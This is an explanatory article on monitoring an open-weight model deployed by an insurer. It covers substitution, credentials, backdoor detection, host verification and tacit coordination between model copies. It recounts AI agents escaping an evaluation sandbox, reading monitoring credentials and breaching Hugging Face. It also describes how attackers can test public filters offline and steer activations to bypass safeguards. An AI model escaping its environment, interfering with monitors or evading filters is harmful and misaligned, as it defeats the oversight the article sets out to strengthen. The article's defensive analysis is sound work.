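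The campaign achieved very little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The campaign might have achieved just as little using ChatGPT, and q compares the two results, so the low view counts don't show that q is low. Another case in the same publication suggests that ChatGPT would have made little difference. A user in a network linked to the pro-Russian Telegram channel Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one batch, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet had over 150,000 views and another had 57. OpenAI thinks the accounts' follower counts probably explain the difference. If the audience matters that much more than the text, q is probably close to 1 for propaganda, because any decent model writes well enough. It may be much lower for breaking into a well-defended network, where a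 small model is more likely to fail.

Switching models may also take little effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied these case studies, notes that the people behind such operations may use different models at different points in their work. Someone with two models already open only has to paste the request into the other one.

Monitoring produced one benefit that the formula omits. Because the person came back with a status report, OpenAI learned which hashtags the campaign was using, found matching posts, banned the account and published what it knew about the wider operation. If the person had used local models for everything, OpenAI would have had nothing to investigate. Blocking accounts may teach other people to use only local models, so a service has some reason to watch a suspicious account for a while before closing it, at least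 when waiting isn't dangerous.

When s and q are both near 1, filters on a small model that runs on any laptop seem to do little to reduce total harm and mostly annoy honest users. But the operator of a service is still responsible for what its own servers do, and it can promise that people won't easily get help with a crime from its copy of the model. That promise is worth making as long as nobody takes it to mean that the crime won't happen.

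### Harm through access

Suppose that users, or the model itself, attempt 20 harmful actions a year with the insurer's data and systems, such as exporting medical files, and that monitoring detects and stops 95% of them. These numbers are invented too. Monitoring then prevents an average of 19 harmful actions a year, however many copies of Kimi K3 run outside the organisation.

The same formula gives this result. Every attempt has to go through the monitored deployment, so m = 1. A blocked user can't succeed with an outside copy, because that copy can't read the insurer's files, so q = 0 and substitution has no effect. The formula reduces to N × d, or 20 × 0.95.

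Nineteen is an average, and one file export can be a disaster. If the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The insurer therefore can't promise that no customer's file will ever get out. It can promise that the existence of outside copies doesn't give a blocked user another way to the files. (The 95% also assumes that attackers can't use the public weights to find ways past the monitor.)

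This promise rests on three premises:

1. Every process that holds the organisation's credentials passes through the monitor.
2. Outside copies hold no such credentials.
3. Reviewers act in time.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a hard test for all of these premises. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on closed models, but the incident is still relevant because the premises concern credentials and people, which an organisation has to manage in much the same way whatever model it runs.

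### Does every process with credentials pass through the monitor?

Staff can bypass an organisation's monitor by using AI outside its systems. If a claims handler pastes a customer's file into a chatbot at home, for example, none of the insurer's filters will check the data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with about 200 outside experts, and with specialists from more than ten American federal agencies. One complaint was that employees who have an approved AI tool still take some questions to their personal accounts, and that the employer doesn't know who is using what on which device. These are workshop remarks, so they don't show how common the problem is.

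Open weights also let employees run their own copies of a model at the office. A claims handler can install Ollama on a work laptop, download a small model and point it at the folder of claims he is allowed to read. An engineer can start a second Kimi K3 on the company's own GPU server. Neither has stolen anything, since the weights are free and both are using their own accounts. Such a copy is an outside copy even though it runs inside the building, because the company's logs and filters don't cover it.

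An agent could do the same. If the insurer's assistant can run commands on a server with GPUs, it can start another copy of the model and give that copy its own credentials. It might also bypass the filter by sending requests directly to the program that serves the model. In Palisade's replication tests, the model first had to break into another machine, but the assistant would already have permission to use this one.

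A guarantee that covers only one copy of the model is therefore weak, and the insurer should instead control permissions and computing resources. The customer database would accept requests only from the program that runs the permission check, so it would refuse even an employee's own script. The check would work the same way whichever model sent the request. Each task would get its own credential, which would work only for that task and expire after, say, ten minutes. The servers could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list, and nobody could start a job on the company's GPUs without registering it first.

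With this arrangement, the engineer's second Kimi K3 can produce any amount of text, but it can't get data from the database. The engineer can still open files himself because his job requires it. The insurer can limit how many he opens in an hour and log them, but monitoring AI won't help if he photographs his screen.

OpenAI's plans after the July incident go in this direction. Its technical report lists better monitoring and alerting, but also network and access protections across its research systems and confined execution, which means running a program where it can reach only what it needs. OpenAI also writes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, it had a good enough detector but wasn't applying it to the agents that needed it. The claim comes from the company under scrutiny, and an attack is easier to catch once you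 know what it looked like, but the explanation is plausible because organisations often watch their customers more closely than their own experiments.

### Can outside copies get the credentials?

OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and whoever holds them may be able to interfere with the monitoring. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained complete control of at least one and obtained more credentials. If a leading AI company can lose hundreds of secrets to its own test agents, an insurer can't assume that its credentials are safe.

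Plentiful, capable outside copies make it more likely that someone steals the insurer's credentials. Attackers can use these copies to look for weak servers or to write phishing emails to the insurer's staff. That is harm through ability, and monitoring the insurer's assistant won't prevent it. An attacker who gets a password this way can also do harm through access. The figure of 19 doesn't depend on how many outside copies exist, as long as the credentials stay safe.

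Unlike weights, a credential can be revoked after it is stolen. Once the issuer revokes it, it stops working for everyone who has it, whether that is a person, the original model or a copy running elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revoking the affected credentials on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

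Revoking a credential doesn't undo what has already been done with it, though. Axios reports that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and revocation can't get those back. This is the main reason to use credentials that expire quickly. A thief who takes one with two minutes left can do only limited damage, even if nobody notices the theft.

### Do reviewers act in time?

OpenAI's monitoring did produce warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company knew in late May that models in testing were using a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the agents later attacked Hugging Face, they did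 much of the damage within 13 hours. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

In the formula, d therefore has to mean the share of attempts that someone *stops*. If the insurer's monitoring detects 95% of harmful actions, but staff step in in time in only 80% of those cases, the insurer prevents about 15 of the 20. If a tenth of the actions also bypass the monitor, the number falls to just under 14. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows how quickly modest failures add up, even when nobody uses an outside copy.

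Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve this on its own. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that it is unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. The on-call staff at OpenAI had to judge an unusual alert during an evaluation, and they understandably let the evaluation continue. An organisation can make that decision in advance by listing the alerts that automatically stop a job until someone has reviewed it.

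The timing of review also depends on whether the action can be reversed. A supervisor who approves each outgoing email can prevent a leak, whereas one who reads the flagged entries on Friday can only discover it. A wrong change to a customer's address can still be corrected on Friday. If supervisors had to approve every action in advance, they would be overwhelmed and would soon approve things without reading them, so it makes sense to require advance approval only for steps that can't be undone, such as sending files out, paying money or deleting records.

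### What an outside copy doesn't have

A stranger who downloads Kimi K3 doesn't get the insurer's credentials, its assistant's memory, its logs or any of its private fine-tuned weights.

A language model doesn't retain earlier conversations on its own. A separate program saves notes and adds them to the model's input next time. The insurer keeps these notes in its own database, so an outside copy starts without any record of which customers the assistant has dealt with or what claims staff asked it last week.

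The logs contain full requests and answers, so they are among the most sensitive data the insurer has. A thief would get customers' details and a record of which tricks the filters had missed. Rao and colleagues also note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Keeping logs private protects customers but makes it harder for two insurers to discover that the same person is attacking both.

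Fine-tuned weights stay private only until someone copies them. If the insurer has trained Kimi K3 on ten years of claims, anyone who steals the resulting weights may be able to extract parts of those claims with the right prompts.

The insurer can replace stolen credentials within minutes. It can't replace the other three, because it has no way to take back a customer's diagnosis or a file of weights once someone has stolen it. These need stronger protection from the start, and the insurer should keep less of them, for example by deleting old logs and removing names before fine-tuning. If a cloud host runs the model, the host may also hold some of this material, so what the insurer can promise depends partly on its contract with the host.

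### Which promises hold

A claim can be true of the insurer's assistant but false of Kimi K3. The table lists typical promises that customers and regulators might want to hear.

| Promise | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We log every request to our assistant." | Holds | The requests pass through the insurer's own software. Copies that staff start privately leave no entry. |
| "We can revoke the assistant's access to our data." | Holds | A cancelled credential stops working for every copy, but data that has left doesn't come back. |
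| "We can shut the assistant down." | Holds for known copies | The insurer controls its own servers, but may not know about every copy on them. |
| "We ban people who misuse it." | Weakens | A banned user loses the insurer's data and tools, and can still run the model elsewhere. |
| "We fix flaws when we find them." | Weakens | The fix reaches the insurer's copy. Other people decide for themselves whether to install it. |
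| "We label everything our assistant writes." | Weakens | Other copies can write similar text without a label. |
| "We can recall the model if it proves dangerous." | Fails | Nobody can delete the copies that others hold. |
| "The licence prevents harmful use." | Fails | A licence only gives someone grounds to sue. |
| "Nobody is using this model to attack hospitals." | Fails | No organisation can see all the copies. |

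If the insurer suspects during a shutdown that an agent has started further copies, it should cancel the credentials before stopping the programs. Its list of running copies may be incomplete, and a missed copy can do little harm through the insurer's systems without credentials.

Whether the insurer can fix a flaw depends on the kind of harm the flaw allows. Suppose Kimi K3 obeys instructions hidden in customers' emails, and someone uses this to have files sent to an outside address. Within the hour, the insurer can remove the assistant's permission to write to outside addresses, without changing the weights. The insurer can therefore make a strong promise to fix flaws that allow harm through access, even if the model itself never improves. It can also return to an earlier version of its own assistant at any time, if it has kept the old weights.

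Licences are weak because they are hard to enforce. A developer first has to find out about a violation, and then needs a court with jurisdiction over the violator. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence explicitly prohibited military use.

The labels in the table could be visible notices or watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the text that a program can detect. Tse and colleagues explain that a company serving a closed model can add them as the model generates text, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave them out or remove any that the developer has trained into the weights. The insurer can say that a labelled letter came from its assistant, but not that an unlabelled one was written by a human.

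Monitoring one deployment supports claims about worldwide use least of all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes some misuse of open-weight models as "unmonitorable". A transparency index that Rao and colleagues cite found that developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers track that use and report it. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at indirect signs, such as abuse of similar closed services and openly published modified versions. These signs can show that a type of misuse exists, but not that it is rare.

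### How to word a promise

In its account of the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI wrote that the posts it had found "did not appear to have been generated using our models". It could say this because it has records of what people do with ChatGPT. The insurer has records only of its own deployment of Kimi K3, so if a fraudulent letter turns up, it can't say that Kimi K3 didn't write it. It can search its logs and say that its own deployment didn't, which is probably the claim it needs in a dispute with a customer.

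The insurer can test its assistant with the monitoring in place and report how it behaves, but neither the insurer nor Moonshot AI can use a good result to reassure people about other copies of the model.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers of open-weight models to document their models clearly and warn deploying organisations about the risks. Those organisations have to make the promises about logs, permissions and shutdown, because only they can keep those promises.

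How much these promises are worth depends on what the organisation does. A public chat service that runs Kimi K3 for strangers and gives it no tools has little access to protect, apart from its users' conversations. Most of its monitoring targets harm through ability, and much of the benefit is lost because people can run the same weights elsewhere. The insurer's assistant serves a few hundred known employees, and the worst things it could do involve customers' files and money. The insurer could tell its regulator that no AI model can open a customer's file without passing a permission check, that it logs every check, and that it can cancel the permission within minutes. If it has built its systems that way, the statement is true of every copy of Kimi K3, including copies the insurer doesn't know about.

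## Do public weights make the monitoring weaker or stronger?

In the earlier example, the insurer's monitor stopped 95% of harmful actions, but that figure assumed attackers couldn't use the public weights to find ways past the monitor. They can at least try, because anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can study an exact copy for as long as they like. The insurer sees none of this work and has no account to ban.

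### What the outsider still lacks

A download of Kimi K3 doesn't include the insurer's filters, the scores at which they block a request, the insurer's permission tables or any privately fine-tuned weights. A trick that works on the downloaded copy may therefore fail on the insurer's assistant, and each failed attempt leaves a log entry under a user's name.

Public weights weaken the permission check the least, because its result doesn't depend on how well an attacker understands K3. The filters matter too, because an attacker could still trick the assistant into misusing a file that the handler is allowed to open.

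Private fine-tuning offers less protection than it might seem to, because a weakness in the original model may well survive it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 examples. After only 42 training steps, a statistical test could tell the result from the original in more than half of trials, even on text unrelated to the examples. But such a test can detect slight differences, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning removes the original's weaknesses.

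The loss is much greater when the monitor is itself an unmodified public model. Some developers publish a filter along with their weights, and a company may install it unchanged. An outsider then has exact copies of both the assistant and the filter, and can test in private how the filter will classify a request. A detection rate measured on ordinary users is a poor guide to how well the filter will catch someone who has tested requests this way. The insurer can regain some secrecy by fine-tuning the filter on its own examples, or by adding a second monitor that works differently. Using one copy of K3 to monitor another is also weak, because text that misleads one copy may mislead the other.

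### One flaw in many deployments

A weakness in one copy of a model is also in every exact copy, and often in versions derived from it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) report in *Watch the Weights* that by July 2025 Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications is built on a few open models, biases, vulnerabilities and even an ability to game monitoring can spread to all of those applications and make them fail together.

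Suppose ten insurers each use a different model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw (the numbers are invented). The chance that all ten insurers are vulnerable at once is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use Kimi K3, that chance is 5%. Each insurer's own risk is 5% either way, so a single company may not care which models the others use, but their regulator should.

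Closed models have shared flaws too, since thousands of companies send requests to the same few versions of Claude. But the host can fix a flaw for all of those companies at once.

A company that buys from two vendors to avoid shared flaws may end up with the same model twice. The American company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) compared the habits of 94 models when they answer one-word questions and found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Parikh notes that this doesn't prove that one comes from the other. But a customer who cares about shared flaws would have good reason to ask Writer what Palmyra X5 is based on.

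### Reading a model's activations

The insurer can study its copy of K3 as closely as the outsider can, and it also has the real traffic. As a model processes text, each layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. A customer of a closed service normally gets only the text. An organisation that runs the weights itself can record the activations and look for patterns that accompany problems, perhaps before the model has written anything suspicious.

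The simplest way to detect attacks from a model's activations is to train a small classifier on the activations from harmless requests and from attacks. This requires many examples of attacks, and the insurer may have seen only three. Other methods look for unusual clusters without labelled examples, but they also need enough bad cases for a cluster to form. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A standard clustering method separated the triggered requests from the others when it had 313 of them, but not when it had 10.

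They also cite a benchmark in which one popular method for interpreting activations scored 0.702 out of 1 at recognising a concept when half the examples contained it. The score fell to 0.239 when only 1% of the examples did, as would be more typical of real monitoring.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, needs the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base model, but no examples of attacks. Suppose the insurer finds a version of K3 online that a stranger has fine-tuned for insurance work, and wants to know what else the stranger trained it to do.

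The weights of each layer form large tables of numbers (matrices). For two matrices in each layer, the method subtracts the base from the fine-tuned version:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, then splits ΔW into separate directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The method keeps the top 20 from each matrix, or 40 per layer. The idea is that fine-tuning for a new behaviour changes the weights mostly along a few directions, and that the activations line up with one of those directions when the behaviour occurs.

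The monitor measures this with cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two directions align. It records the highest and lowest similarity that ordinary traffic has produced for each direction. It flags any request whose similarity falls outside this range, then widens the range to include the new value.

The false alarms become rarer as requests accumulate. If all requests so far have been ordinary, the next ordinary one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, where n is the number of requests including this one, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls below 1% after 256,000 requests. At 15,000 requests a day, the insurer reaches that number in less than three weeks.

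Zhong and Raghunathan tested this method on nine sets of models with backdoors. It flagged between 93% and 100% of the replies to triggered requests in eight sets, and false alarms stayed below 1% in all nine. In the ninth set it flagged only 67%, although they claim in their summary that it flagged at least 93% in every set. They think the rate was lower because the trigger used the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary chats used to set the range. The method did much better when they repeated the test with different words, so a trigger made of everyday words may be harder to catch.

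The method was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject. It detected between 36% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten material, depending on the model.

A comparison with the base wouldn't show the insurer anything that was already in the base. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the calculation on a model's weights alone, but it worked perfectly for some models and hardly better than chance for others. Their results may not hold for K3, which has about 350 times as many weights as the commercial models they examined, which had 7 or 8 billion.

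The same directions also help attackers. Zhong and Raghunathan pushed the activations along them and added a short piece of text, which raised the share of harmful requests that a safeguarded model obeyed from under 10% to 82%. Pushing the activations requires control over the running model, so someone with an outside copy can do it but a user of the insurer's assistant can't.

### Rerunning an incident

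Suppose the assistant emails a customer's file to the wrong address. The insurer can go back and examine what the model did if it has kept the exact weights, the settings under which the model ran, and the complete input, including standing instructions and the contents of any files the assistant opened.

Running the request again may give a different answer. The program picks tokens at random, although the insurer can repeat the same draws if it has logged the seed, the number that starts them. Rounding is the harder problem. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that sent the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3 235B and got 80 different answers, even though the model always took the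 most likely token. Special software can remove this variation if the hardware and program stay the same, so an organisation that wants exact reruns needs to set it up before an incident.

The investigator can usually skip an exact rerun, though, and feed Tuesday's whole transcript back through the model in a single pass, which is faster. This gives almost the same probabilities and activations as the original run at each token the assistant wrote. She can find the point where the request to send the email became likely, then delete a suspicious sentence from the customer's letter and see whether the probability drops. If it does, the letter probably contained a hidden instruction, and the insurer knows what to filter.

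A pass like this can also test the log. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched between two honest systems when the right seed was used. If far fewer match, someone has altered the log or the server was running something else.

With a closed model, only the developer can do most of this, and perhaps not for long. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) notes that providers may update closed models without documenting it, and nobody outside the company can then repeat an earlier result. The insurer's own copy of the weights changes only when someone at the insurer changes it. This also keeps the monitor accurate, because a range of normal activations measured on one version may be useless for the next.

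The insurer also gets some free help from outside researchers. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time. Tse and colleagues add that outside testers can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the same tools as the attackers. A company with no AI researchers can read the published findings and adjust its filters. Attackers can read them too, so the company should make those changes promptly.

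### How Hugging Face investigated the July attack

Hugging Face urgently needed an open-weight model in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The company had a record of more than 17,000 events to work through, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent this material to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

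The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attackers' data or the credentials in it left the company.

OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when the two security teams made contact. The only evidence for the refusals is Hugging Face's own account. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that its co-founder Thomas Wolf told an audience in Helsinki that the team had tried several models. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, but it also wrote that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

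In the terms of the earlier formula, Hugging Face was a user blocked by mistake who turned to another model and did better there.

AI companies drew different lessons. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells chips for running AI models, announced an Open Secure AI Alliance within two weeks, arguing that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models may help attackers more in some cases, and that testing before release should settle the question. The article concludes that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. That goes further than Hugging Face's account, which suggests that the analysis would have taken days.

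A closed provider could also have solved the problem by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer filters, but they would have to agree on this before the attack. Hugging Face's own advice, to have a capable model tested and ready, also requires preparation. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. A small firm probably doesn't own the hardware to run GLM-5.2, but could rent it for a few days if someone has already worked out how.

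### Checking which model is running

All these methods depend on the insurer knowing which weights it is using. If it has the files, it can compare their checksums with those of the official release. This takes minutes and has practically no chance of a false match. The insurer should repeat the check on the server that answers requests, since a correct file on one disk doesn't prove that the program loaded that file.

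A customer who rents K3 from a cloud host sees only the text it produces and cannot check the weight files. The host could save money by serving a compressed version or a cheaper model. But because the weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy elsewhere and compare the outputs.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether a hosted model matches the public weights. They gave the hosted copy and a reference copy the same 25 prompts, collected about ten replies to each, and measured whether replies differed more between the two copies than within each one. They tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models and found that 11 gave different replies from Meta's weights. Some differed more than a different model would have.

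Honest hosts differ too. A host may change how randomly the model picks tokens, or add its own instructions before the customer's text. Parikh cites an experiment in which such added instructions made the 2024 test reject genuine models 67% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these differences. It calculates how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look out of place. This method is suited to catching a host that secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

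*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) covers a similar kind of cheating, in which the substitute takes over some of the turns in a conversation. Karvonen and colleagues looked at subtler changes such as compression, and made use of the random seed. The program adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature controls how random the choice of token is. A customer who knows the seed can recreate the random numbers, so an honest host has almost no freedom in which tokens it returns. The test measures how far each returned token falls short of the one the customer's copy of the model would have picked, then averages the shortfall over many tokens.

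| Test | What it looked for | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compression or watermarks, in about 250 short replies | 77% (median) | 5%, by design |
| *API-TAIL* | A host that swaps 10% of 200 replies | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest hosts |
| *Contagious Fingerprints* | A substitute in a quarter of turns, after eight turns | 35–36% | 1–11% |
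| Karvonen and colleagues | Four-bit compression, in 300 tokens with a known seed | Almost perfect (above 0.999, where 1 is perfect) | Scored at 1% |

These figures come from different experiments, so the table doesn't rank the tests. With longer replies and the host's default settings, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% swap to an earlier Qwen release of the same size, served from its developer's own platform, even at 400 requests. With short replies and fixed settings, it caught the same substitute 71% of the time at 400 requests. TokenRhythm also found that adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from 2024, never detected a 10% swap once adjusted to tolerate honest differences. The TokenRhythm researchers ran that comparison themselves and have an interest in the result. The seed method had trouble detecting a slightly wrong temperature in one model when the honest machines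 used different chips.

The most recent survey of hosts is fairly reassuring. Parikh sent questions such as "Name a poet" to 96 hosted versions of 13 open models and compared the one-word answers with a profile of each model. With forty answers, this method picks the right model out of 94 about 92% of the time. Answers from 92 of the 96 hosts matched the model they claimed to serve. One host that advertised Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. The model gave its name as Gemma 4 when asked, and the bills matched Gemma 4's way of counting tokens. Another mismatch probably came from a setting that turns off the model's reasoning, and two remain unexplained.

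The two studies tested for different things, so this doesn't show that hosts have become more honest since 2024. Gao and colleagues looked for any difference from the original, while Parikh asked which model was the closest match, and a compressed copy of K3 will usually still be closest to K3. A stricter comparison between hosts of the same model flagged 22 of Parikh's 96. Some of those differences came from harmless settings, but others may matter to customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of one model also vary in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors.

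A customer should be slow to accuse a host of cheating. If 95 of 96 hosts are honest, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will wrongly flag about five of them and catch at most one cheating host. A failed test is a reason to test again and then ask the host about it. A pass isn't proof of honesty either, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns, because the test covers only the sampled replies. A host that recognises test questions could send those to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.

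Cryptography could close this gap. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a service that publishes a fingerprint of its model and then has to prove that it computed a random selection of its replies properly. The auditor reveals who they are only after receiving the reply. The proofs are still slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong needed about 21 minutes to prove five of the 163 parts of one run of a model with 70 billion weights, although checking the proof took under a minute. Public weights make these schemes simpler, because anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the downloaded weights. *Sable* (2026) in its current form works only for open-weight models, because its proofs reveal information about the weights.

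### A large developer and a small firm

Before Moonshot AI published K3's weights, it could already read the activations, rerun incidents and check its own files. Publishing added outside audits but also gave attackers an exact copy to study, which probably makes the monitoring of Moonshot AI's own service weaker overall. A large developer can reduce this loss by keeping its filters private and updating them often. It may also have good reasons to publish that are unrelated to monitoring.

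A small firm doesn't have the weights of any leading model unless someone publishes them. If it rents a closed model, the developer's staff watch for abuse and fix flaws for all customers, but the firm can't inspect the model's internals, and a filter may block its requests during an emergency. With an open-weight model, the firm can do everything described in this section if it has someone who knows how. If a ten-person firm installs a public model behind a public filter and never updates either one, it takes on all the drawbacks of public weights and gets almost none of the benefits. It would probably be safer with a closed service.

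Some of the gains are cheap, though. Checksums are free, Parikh's survey cost $7.20, and one *API-TAIL* audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a GPU. A firm that rents an open-weight model can afford to check its host every month, even if it never examines the model's activations.

The insurer has its own servers, a few engineers and full logs, so it can also keep every version of the weights it has used, rerun anything suspicious and compare any fine-tuned model with its base before installing it. For a company like that, public weights probably make the monitoring stronger, as long as it has at least one filter that an attacker can't download.

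## Could a monitored model and an unmonitored copy act together?

The insurer can monitor only what its own copy of Kimi K3 reads and writes, while a stranger may be running another copy with identical weights. The two copies may seem like one AI in two places, able to plan something the insurer would never see.

The copies are separate processes, each with its own memory. While the insurer's copy summarises a claim, the stranger's may be writing a poem, and neither has a record of what the other is doing. Switching one off has no effect on the other. Information passes between them only if a person or program transfers it.

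The copies share the same dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain input, but they rarely get the same input. The insurer's copy starts every task with instructions about claims and privacy, while the stranger may have told his copy never to refuse anything. Because those instructions are part of the input, they can make the two copies behave differently without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning can increase the difference because it changes the dispositions themselves.

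*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) counts two AI agents as exact copies in their decisions only if they have the same base model, compression, surrounding software and prompt. The insurer's assistant and an outside copy will almost never meet that standard, even if their weights are identical.

### What joint action would require

Two copies can do something harmful together only if their goals are compatible, each has some reason to rely on the other, and each can contribute something.

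The easiest part of joint action to imagine is what each copy could contribute. An outside copy can work for weeks without a filter, and the insurer's assistant can open customers' files. The assistant's permissions still limit what it can contribute, whatever it is trying to do.

Compatible goals are harder to get. Most of what looks like a model's goal comes from its instructions, and the insurer's instructions are about settling claims. A harmful goal that both copies had from the start would have to be in the weights. Somebody could have trained it in before the release, as with the backdoors described earlier, or it could have arisen by accident during training. Otherwise, one copy would have to acquire the goal from something it read.

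It matters whether each copy has a reason to rely on the other, because half a plan is often useless. People usually get this assurance by talking to each other. Two copies could also communicate, if one writes text that the other later reads, or they could cooperate without contact, if each correctly guesses what the other will do. The difference matters to the insurer because its monitor can search text for signs of a plan but can't detect an understanding that nobody wrote down.

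### Cooperation without contact

The main worry is that a monitored copy could leave harmful actions to unmonitored copies. Its monitor would then find nothing, so a clean log is no evidence about the other copies. Getting that evidence requires testing how the weights behave without the insurer's instructions and filters. Because the weights are public, any researcher can do this in a sealed test environment. The result would be more informative than the log, though a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

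Leaving harm to others requires very little coordination. For anything more elaborate, the copies would have to settle on the same plan without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people do this. If two strangers can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, many people choose 1, 50 or 100, which are called focal points because they stand out.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind. They measured the results with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players picked at random have chosen the same option:

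coordination index = sum of m × (m − 1) over all options, divided by n × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of players and m is the number who chose a given option. Suppose ten instances of a model choose among four options, which get 7, 2, 1 and 0 votes. The first option gives 7 × 6 = 42 matching pairs, counting each pair in both directions. The second gives 2 × 1 = 2, and the last two give none. There are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs in total, so the index is 44/90, or about 0.49. Players choosing at random would match a quarter of the time, so these ten match about twice as often.

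The comparison with people used 28 questions that other researchers had put to about 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were either to pick an answer, to guess what a partner would pick, or to coordinate with the partner. The main comparison covered seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, with 90 runs for each question.

When told just to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the instructions mentioned a partner. They stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, particularly where the natural answer depended on culture.

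Models from a single family coordinated much better than a mixed group, which Aharon and colleagues attribute to less varied answers. This suggests that the models often agree because they have similar habits, without working out what the other will do. More reasoning didn't help. When gpt-oss-120b was allowed to reason for longer, it often produced an elaborate argument and then chose by position, for example by taking the first option in a shuffled list.

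The insurer's copy of Kimi K3 and outside copies would therefore probably give similar answers to the same question. But carrying out a plan together is much harder than agreeing on an answer. A plan often requires the participants to do different things, and two copies with the same habits may both choose the same job. They would also have to recognise that they faced the same problem, even though one is reading insurance claims and the other is doing something else.

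### Would a model rely on a copy of itself?

Guessing correctly isn't enough when relying on the other player is risky. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. Two players who defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

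A model that believes it is playing a copy of itself might reason that if it cooperates, the copy will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because the model's choice is evidence of what its copy will choose, while causal decision theorists reject it because the model's choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything.

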